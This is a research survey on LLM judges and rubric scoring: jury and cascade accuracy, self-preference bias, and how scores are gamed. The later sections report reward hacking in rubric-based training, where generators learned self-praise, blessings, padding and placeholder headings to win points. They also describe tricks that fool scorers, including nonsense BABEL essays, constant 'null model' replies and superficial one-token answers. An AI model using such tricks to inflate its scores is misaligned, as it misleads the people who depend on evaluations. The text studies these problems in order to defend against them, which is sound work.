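A jury combines several scorers' verdicts, usually by majority vote or, for ordered levels, by taking the median. It corrects one scorer's error only if enough of the others get that item right. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the median of the three LLM judges matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of Jev's 84 most confident errors. This jury was not more accurate than the best single scorer among Jev and the LLM judges on any of the nine panels, and on the learners' essays it was 12.8 points less accurate. Adding Jev or the Decider as a fourth juror did not make the jury significantly more accurate than the best single scorer either.

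Kohli's jury of nine models was right on 72.0% of items in the main dataset, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). On two other datasets, the jury was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points behind the best model. Statistical methods that give more weight to reliable judges barely helped. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem when models answer questions instead of grading. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

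Comparing a jury with the best single scorer is a demanding test, because a researcher needs human labels to know which scorer is best. Kohli's jury was about 4.5 points more accurate than the average of its members, so a jury may be a sensible choice when no labels are available. With even a few hundred labels, choosing the best scorer is likely to be cheaper than using a jury and at least as accurate.

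### Cascades

A cascade uses a cheap scorer for every item and sends the doubtful ones to a more expensive scorer, the fallback. The two approaches differ only on the items that the cheap scorer keeps, so the cascade's gain over using the fallback alone is

gain = share of items kept × (cheap scorer's accuracy on kept items − fallback's accuracy on kept items)

In Jev's best case on HealthBench, the cascade kept Jev's scores for 66.5% of the items and sent the rest to Gemini. Jev was about three points more accurate than Gemini on the items it kept, so the gain over using Gemini alone was 0.665 × 3, or about 2.0 points. If the two scorers had made the same errors on those items, the gain would have been zero.

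Jev's confidence helped predict its errors on most panels, so it often sent the right items to the fallback. But the LLM judges would also have made most of the errors Jev made on the items it kept, and Jev was rarely right where they were wrong. With the three original LLM judges as fallbacks, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single scorer by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same items they used for testing. Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points, mainly because the Decider was already the best single scorer on most panels. When Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, with LLM judges that read one criterion at a time, the cascades that started with Jev did worse than the best single scorer on six of nine panels.

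The main benefit of a cascade was its lower cost. On six panels, a cascade that started with Jev cost 16–48% as much as the best LLM judge and was 0.2 to 1.8 points less accurate on held-out texts. It saved almost nothing on the learners' essays, where Jev's confidence did not predict its errors, so matching Gemini's accuracy meant sending Gemini nearly every item.

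## Do scorers favour text like their own?

In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench experiment, GPT and Gemini each ranked their own answers first. Gemini's ranking may have been fair, because Qwen and Claude also put Gemini first, but no other judge put GPT first.

A model may give its own text a high score for three reasons. It may give every generator's text high scores, which is an offset. Its text may be better, in which case the high score is correct. Or it may miss faults in its own text that it would detect in another model's. Only the last is self-preference, and the scores alone do not distinguish it from the other two.

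### A ratio of false positive rates

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate these cases by looking only at the criteria that a text fails. A judge's false positive rate for a generator is the share of those failed criteria that the judge marks as met. The measure of self-preference is then

ratio = false positive rate on the judge's own text / average false positive rate on unrelated models' text

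Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30% of the criteria that its own replies fail and 20% of those that unrelated models' replies fail. The ratio of these rates is 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of failed criteria for every model, including itself, is lenient, but its ratio is 1. The calculation uses only criteria that a text fails, so credit the text deserves does not affect the ratio.

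This measure requires knowing which criteria a text actually fails. Pombal and colleagues therefore began with two benchmarks whose answers a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests that the code must pass. Twelve models from five families wrote answers, and each model then judged all the answers, one criterion at a time.

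The median ratio on IFEval was 1.07. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so. The ratios varied much more on LiveCodeBench. The table shows six of the judges, and its last column estimates how much the extra false positives raise a judge's own pass rate above what it would be if the judge treated its own code like code from unrelated models.

| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio | Gain in own pass rate |
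|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 points |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | −0.6 points |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, but it also had the highest ratio of its false positive rate on its own code to its rate on unrelated models' code. Its code failed only 337 of 5,685 tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures (38%), but these errors made up less than 0.2% of all its verdicts, so they had little effect on its overall accuracy. Its false positive rate on unrelated models' code was so low that even a moderate rate on its own code produced a large ratio.

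A high ratio therefore does not mean a large distortion in scores. Maverick's ratio was only 1.34, but its own pass rate rose more than three times as much as GPT-5's. This happened because Maverick's code failed far more tests and, as a scorer, it marked most of those failures as passes.

GPT-5's ratio may also be high partly because its mistakes are harder to spot. About 65% of its failed tests were on code that the twelve judges found hard to assess, compared with 19% for the weakest generator, Gemma 3 4B. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups that contained enough of its failures. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the hardest of these groups and to 1.98 in the next, so difficulty may explain much of that judge's apparent self-preference.

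### Subjective criteria

HealthBench has no program that can determine whether a reply meets a criterion, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five LLM judges, one from each family, as the reference. The last column below shows the difference between each judge's score for its own replies and the reference score, minus the judge's average offset.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio | Relative gain in own score |
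|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.2% | 12.5% | 0.90 | +1.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.2 points |

The largest gain, 10.9 points, probably overstates Gemma's self-preference. A judge that wrongly passes half of all unmet criteria, whoever wrote the text, and makes no other errors will seem to favour weak generators. It gives a generator that meets 40% of its criteria a score of 70%, which is 30 points too high, and one that meets 70% a score of 85%, which is 15 points too high. Subtracting the average error of 22.5 points leaves the weaker generator with an apparent gain of 7.5 points. Gemma 3 4B was a lenient judge and one of the weaker generators, so it would benefit from this effect even without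 self-preference. GPT-5 was the strongest generator, so the effect would work against it, which makes its gain of 4.6 points better evidence of self-preference.

The ratios also depend on the comparison. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's replies only with those of generators of similar quality, Claude Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and GPT-5's fell from 1.54 to 1.38. When they removed each judge's own family from the reference vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

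A more basic problem is that a "false positive" here means only that the scorer disagreed with the majority vote of other language models. On HealthBench's physician-labelled examples, GPT-5 had a macro-F1 of 0.64, and four of the five models in the reference vote had 0.61 to 0.68. GPT-5 may therefore sometimes be right when it disagrees with the majority about its own reply.

Self-preference seems to affect some criteria more than others. On a criterion with negative points, a judge overrates a reply by missing a fault. Pombal and colleagues found that judging its own text raised a judge's odds of overrating by about 8% more on negative criteria than on positive ones. The estimated effects were larger for certain topics, with the odds doubling for emergency referrals and rising more than sixfold for communication. The communication estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from about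 1.1 to 38.

### Pairwise comparison and juries

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that the open-weight models showed much less self-preference when judging yes/no criteria than when choosing the better of two answers, another common method. The researchers suggest that seeing both answers makes it easier for a judge to identify its own. Asking judges directly for the fraction of criteria met gave about the same self-preference as having them judge each criterion.

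Combining the verdicts of several judges can reduce the effect of each judge's preference for its own text. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges from different model families. The self-preference ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

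GPT-5's vote alone cannot explain the jury's remaining ratio of 4.18. A majority of five needs three votes, so at least two judges from other families must also have passed each failure the jury passed. Their errors are better explained by GPT-5's mistakes being hard to spot than by judges favouring text like their own.

Another approach is to exclude related judges. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models without human labels, drops every judge from the same company as the generator, so no company's model can directly raise its own family's score. But different generators then face different sets of judges, and a generator's score may rise or fall because the rule removed a strict or lenient judge.

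### A control group for self-preference

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of what earlier studies called self-preference was ordinary error. Those studies often gave a judge its own wrong answer alongside a better one from another model, and counted it as self-preference if the judge chose its own. But a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is better, and would often choose the wrong one whoever wrote it.

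One control for self-preference replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the better answer unchanged. If the judge votes for the replacement as often as it voted for its own answer, it has shown no preference for its own text.

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
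| Gemma 2 9B | Mathematics | 40.8% | −1.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the control removes 83% of the original figure (1 − 6.8/39.1). Roytburg and colleagues report an average reduction of 89.6%, which they attribute to the judges' uncertainty. This matches the unweighted average over 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the judge chose the other model's wrong answer more often than its own. Counting them as 100% would lower the average to about 85%, which hardly changes the conclusion. However, the reductions varied widely, and larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference.

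This objection applies less to Pombal and colleagues' study, because their ratio compares a judge's errors on its own text with its errors on other models' text. At the median ratio of 1.07 on IFEval, about 7% of a judge's false positives (1 − 1/1.07) are in excess of the comparison rate. This is close to the 10.4% that remained on average in Roytburg and colleagues' study, so the two studies' results roughly agree for most judges on simple criteria.

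They differ most on GPT-5's judgements of code. The ordinary ratio compares failures on different tests, and GPT-5 tended to fail only the hard ones. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 7.1 against GPT-OSS-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Even at the lowest ratio, about 82% of GPT-5's false positives on those tests would not have occurred at the comparison rate, so uncertainty about hard tests cannot explain most of them.

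The two programs may still have failed the same test for different reasons, one through an obvious bug and the other through a subtle one. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by also using replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar results. Nobody has reported the equivalent check for GPT-5's code. Roytburg and colleagues also used older models and studied only pairwise comparison, so their 89.6% is not an estimate for current judges that score criteria.

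### Newer judges and medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model answered every question, then scored all eight unlabelled answers on five criteria and ranked them. The main measure compares the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer.

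| Judge | Ranked its own answer higher by | Score for its own answer, compared with other judges (0–5 scale) | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 places | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 places | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 places | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 places | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 places | 0.00 | 18.8% |

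All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Scores alone would have hidden this preference in Terra, which gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did. It still ranked them above almost all the other answers, presumably because it scored those even lower. Opus also ranked its own answers above nearly all others, but the other judges already placed them about second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place.

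Removing the criteria made little difference, with an average of 1.26 places on a random sample of 100 questions. But the judges did not have to base their rankings on their criterion scores, so this does not show whether a total calculated from those scores would have the same bias.

These results also lack a human reference, because the physicians' review was incomplete. Each judge favoured its own answers more than the other judges did, but the results don't show which judge was right. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol might reward a feature that physicians would also reward but the other judges would not.

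### Recognition, familiarity and repeated mistakes

Two explanations date from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, while Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri attributed the preference to familiar wording, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

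perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. Text that a model finds predictable has low perplexity, and its own text usually does. A judge that favours predictable wording would therefore tend to favour its own text without recognising it.

Pombal and colleagues tested self-recognition and familiarity as explanations on their nine open-weight judges. They asked each judge whether it had written a text. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own code that they identified as theirs and 0.72 for the rest of their own code. This fits self-recognition, but the judges may also have been more likely to identify code as theirs when they rated it correct. Familiarity did not explain the whole effect, since the ratio was still 1.48 among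 the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity.

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the models' selections from 1 to 7. The selections differed enough that a simple statistical classifier identified their source 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same ratings, the average preference for a model's own selections was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but the average effect was not significant in a statistical model that let the preference vary by judge.

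In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that each selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points on average, whoever had made the selection. Ansari and colleagues found no such increase when they showed the models' names, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A judge may recognise itself less readily from a model name than from the words "your own". Hiding the names would have removed almost none of the self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study.

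A model may also overrate its own answers because it repeats its mistakes. If it misreads a programming problem, it may write code that fits the misreading and later judge the code by the same misreading. The code would then get an unearned high score even if the model had no preference for its own style. This could help explain GPT-5's high ratio on LiveCodeBench.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed two earlier experiments. In the first, by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. All five often preferred the model's version. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But the models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from their general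 tastes, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment would very probably have detected a self-preference of five points.

In the second experiment, by Tan and colleagues, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The models favoured their own text by about 15 points, much more than in the first experiment. Żatuchin points out that a model's passage restates information already stored in the model, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for the model's own text from agreement with the content. All these models are old, and neither experiment used a rubric.

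The preference that the judges shared in the first experiment matters when a study compares model-written text with human writing, because every judge may then overrate the model-written text, even if none favours its own text over other models' text.

### Relatives and training data

Self-preference can extend to related models. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to pass a failure in GPT-OSS-120B's code as one in unrelated models' code. When GPT-OSS-120B judged GPT-5's code, the ratio was 8.95. For most other judges, the ratio for related models was between 1 and 1.7.

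The effect is sometimes too small to change a ranking. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, analysed 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each generator's quality, it found that judges were somewhat less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable. The order of the generators stayed largely the same.

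Models from different companies can also be related through their training data. *Preference Leakage*, a 2025 paper that Pombal and colleagues cite, found that judges favoured text by models trained on those judges' output. If a start-up trains a chatbot on GPT's replies and then uses GPT to compare it with a rival, GPT may favour the start-up's chatbot. Excluding judges from the start-up's own model family would not prevent this, because GPT belongs to another company. Companies often do not disclose their training data, so a researcher may be unable to tell which judges are independent.

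### Length and formatting

A judge can favour its own text because it gives too much credit for a feature that is more common in that text. Suppose a judge gives long replies 0.5 points more than they deserve. If 80% of its own replies are long but only 40% of a rival's are, its own average rises by 0.2 points more than the rival's. The judge would give the same bonus to any model's long replies, so matching the lengths of the replies could remove the advantage.

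Judges tend to reward such features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the models it tested, which included LLM judges, preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. In Ansari and colleagues' study, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after adjusting for the judge, the question and the generator. The longer answers may have been more complete, which was one of the criteria. Without the physicians' verdicts, the study cannot show whether they deserved their higher ranks or benefited from a bias towards length.

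The link between length and self-preference is less consistent. In Pombal and colleagues' study, the average ratio on HealthBench rose from 0.96 for the judges' shortest replies to 1.10 for their longest. On LiveCodeBench, it rose from 0.90 to 5.32, perhaps because mistakes in long programs are harder to find. Ansari and colleagues found less self-preference when answers to single questions were longer than usual, but more when conversations with simulated patients were longer than usual.

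Overall style probably matters more than length alone. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies style and the data used in the later stages of training as influences on self-preference. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. This suggests that wording and layout cause a substantial part of this preference, though rewriting can also change how clear or complete an answer is.

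More reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

### Scorers that write nothing

A classifier that only returns probabilities writes no text, but it may still favour text by the language model it is based on. Perplexity's Decider, for example, is a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, so it may rate writing much as Qwen does. A classifier could also favour text by the models that labelled its training examples, or model-written text in general.

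The closest direct test used reward models, which give responses numerical scores without generating text. Developers usually build them by training an existing language model on choices that people or models made between responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models built from Llama, Qwen and Tulu, and found that each group ranked text from its own base model or lineage slightly higher than the other groups did. The difference was statistically significant and remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Training data also had an effect, as reward models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's text more than those trained on another dataset did.

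Studies have found that search models, which rank passages by relevance to a query, often put model-written passages above human-written ones with similar meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this preference to training on relevance labels. A scorer can therefore learn to favour model-written text in general, even if it has never generated any.

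Neither test used decision models or written criteria. A researcher could test the Decider by comparing its false positive rates on replies by Qwen3.8-27B and on equally flawed replies by unrelated models. It is unknown which models are related to Jev, so a researcher would have to compare its errors on replies by many models.

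## Can a text earn a high score without being good?

A score is what Page called a prox, because it depends on features that usually accompany quality. Those features predict quality less well once someone searches for high-scoring texts, because adding them is often easier than improving the text.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an LLM judge's score as a sum:

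score = quality + bias + noise

The judge's bias is the points it gives for features that do not make the text better. Suppose that noise is negligible, and that quality accounts for 80% of the variance in scores and an unrelated bias for the other 20%. Scores would then correlate at 0.89 with quality, which would look excellent in a validation study. But that correlation describes ordinary texts, and a writer who learns which features the judge rewards can add them to gain points without any change in quality.

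Someone may deliberately write text that scores well without being good, to pass an exam or climb a leaderboard. A language model trained on the score can gradually learn to do the same without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raised the score.

### Essays written to fool a scorer

The testing company ETS developed e-rater to score essays in exams such as the GRE graduate admissions test. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writers to submit essays that would fool it. According to a summary from NCTE, a US association of English teachers, human readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater came within one point of the readers only 65% of the time. Some essays that received e-rater's top score of 6 got very low scores from people. The 65% does not apply to ordinary essays, because these were written to make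 e-rater fail.

One trick for earning a high score was to repeat text. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that later versions of e-rater flag essays that do this and send them to human raters.

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three undergraduates wrote in 2014. It turns one to three keywords into grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to a paid GRE practice site, and the site's automated scorer, e-rater, gave 16 of them the top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long, just under the site's limit. E-rater scored vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and development and organisation by the number and length of the essay's sections, so an essay could score well without making sense.

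ETS responded with a detector for Babel-generated essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe such defences as an iterative process in which developers evaluate new strategies as they come to light. Their 2023 patent of the same title covers a separate classifier trained on nonsense and good-faith essays.

Perelman objects that no student could use the generator in an exam. But students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and a detector for computer-generated nonsense would probably miss that. The detector also didn't fix e-rater's scoring. In one of the ETS data sets, a newer version of e-rater still gave about 75% of 20,000 nonsense essays a 5 out of 6.

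Evidence of gaming in real exams is less clear. On average, e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because they have students memorise long passages that e-rater rewards but human raters recognise as off topic. Perelman points out that e-rater also misses about half of errors with articles such as "a" and "the", which could explain part of the gap.

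### Replies with no content

LLM judges can also give high scores to irrelevant text. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model", a program that returns the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These scores were among the highest on the benchmarks. The AlpacaEval figure already included a correction for length, a known way to inflate scores, but the correction did not prevent other ways of inflating them.

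Anyone who read two of the null model's replies would have noticed the trick, but the paper warns that an adversary could use a language model to write less obvious ones. The figures apply to the benchmarks and judges of 2024. A new version of Arena-Hard has since come out, which Yorke used with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the old results do not show whether a constant reply would still win on it.

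*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on what should have been an easier task, deciding whether a reply to a reasoning problem matched a reference answer they were given. Judges still accepted superficial replies that solved nothing. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports worst-case false positive rates of 80–90% and lists GPT-4o, Claude 4 and large open models among the affected judges.

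Asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably help, and mid-sized judges sometimes combined accuracy and robustness better than larger ones. Retraining a judge on data augmented to counter such replies substantially reduced false positives, as did leaving the question out of the judge's prompt. Rubric scorers can seldom leave the question out, because most criteria make sense only in light of what the user asked.

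### How training finds a scorer's errors

In the usual method of training on rubric scores, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator writes several replies to the same prompt and a scorer marks each one against the rubric. A program converts each reply's score, or reward, into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

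It then adjusts the generator so that replies with positive advantages become more probable, and repeats this for hundreds of steps.

Suppose eight replies are equally good and deserve 0.60, but two contain a phrase that causes the scorer to credit a criterion wrongly, so they get 0.70. Those two get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. If the two had scored only 0.01 too high, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. A small scoring error can therefore determine which replies training favors whenever the replies are otherwise equal.

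In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, as the training scorer, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later scored the same replies against the same rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as scorer, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off.

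Every 25 steps, the researchers also measured the share of the generator's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The best evidence that the generator was exploiting more errors is that the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores stayed flat, which random fluctuation would not keep producing. The rising share of new credits that were wrong does not prove it, because that share can rise even when the number of wrong credits is constant. If random fluctuation produced 100 wrong credits in every period while new correct credits fell from 156 to 54, the share would rise from 39% to 65%.

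The pattern was the same on HealthBench. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases in which a scorer wrongly gave credit, and grouped the explanations. In 36% of cases, the reply met only some of the requirements in a criterion. In 35%, the reply only implied or left out what the scorer credited, and in 29% it gave a related idea or the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

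In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as scorer and tested it on the hardest HealthBench conversations. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for the same replies peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. By then the replies were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

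Claude cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so a weak scorer is appealing when every reply must be judged during training. Decision models are also cheap enough for this, but training would reinforce their false positives in the same way.

### Which features a generator finds first

An ordinary judge has many biases, so researchers cannot easily tell which one the generator is exploiting. Wang and colleagues therefore added known biases to a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B with a reward equal to the judge's normal rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the reply itself.

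The generator learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The table lists the step at which this began and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in replies with good normal scores than in other replies.

| Training data | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
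| Health conversations | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health conversations | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health conversations | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |

The rank correlation between the two columns of figures is −0.83, but it is based on only six settings. A feature that tends to appear in good replies becomes more common as the replies improve, so the generator soon learns to raise its score by producing that feature. The features that best predict quality may therefore be among the first to become unreliable during training.

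Exploiting the self-praise bonus lowered the health model's HealthBench score from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. Arena-Hard showed much less harm in some runs. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because its LLM judge shares some of the planted preferences.

### When the rubric is at fault

A generator can also exploit a rubric that the scorer applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare replies from before and after the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's reply on 78.4% when it did not. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

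The verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, so they do not prove that the replies got worse. But LLM judges usually favour longer replies, and here they preferred the shorter ones.

A plausible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a reply should contain, and less than 9% was on errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in a reply than all the ways a reply can mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria for required content that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met for errors and unwanted material fell slightly.

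*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes high scores for poor answers to the weighted total. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Coverage, the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The training did not use these consensus criteria, which include, for example, whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

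Even before training, a reply could earn a higher reward by dropping its most important advice and naming one more relevant item without discussing it. In 300 replies from the untrained model, naming such an item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. By comparison, a paraphrase changed it by about 1 point.

The study then changed the training in several ways. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the results.

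| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate criteria, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must be met together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the replies barely helped, which suggests that length was not the main problem. Grouping helped because a reply could no longer use easy points to make up for missing an essential criterion. In the earlier rubric for chest pain, a reply that uses plain language and asks about breathlessness earns 6 of 16 points even if it never tells the patient to call an ambulance. If those three criteria were grouped, the same reply would earn nothing.

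The study's own method, in the last row, did no better than asking for one overall score based on the whole list. Both methods recovered less than half of the lost appropriateness. Points from different groups still add up, so a generator can still raise its score by adding material.

### Evidence that rubric training helps

Training on rubrics often improves models too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training raised the average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6 for Qwen3-4B and from 44.0 to 50.4 for Qwen3-8B. Most of the benchmarks rely on LLM judges, which may share the training scorer's biases, but two are exams with answer keys, which avoid this problem. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 4B model gained 3.6 points and the 8B model gained 6.9. On MedQA, a medical exam, the 4B model lost 2.6 points and the 8B model was almost unchanged.

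The effect also depends on the kind of text. When two judges compared replies without a rubric, both preferred the trained model's replies on writing at least 98% of the time, but preferred the untrained model's replies on medicine. On science, one judge preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%.

When Wang and colleagues trained their instruction-following model without a planted bias, its score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. The gain is small and comes from a single run. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that checklists work better as training signals than reward models that give a single score, so replacing rubrics with such a model may not be an improvement.

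### Defences during training

Using a stronger scorer in training made the largest difference in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but it can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. Another defence is to require the scorer to give evidence for its scores. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that some trained replies earned marks by claiming to be correct. Scores fell when the researchers regraded the replies with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion and could not give credit for such claims alone. Requiring evidence hardly changed agreement with human graders in Hong and colleagues' study of ordinary texts, but it may matter more when training has already pushed replies towards a scorer's weaknesses.

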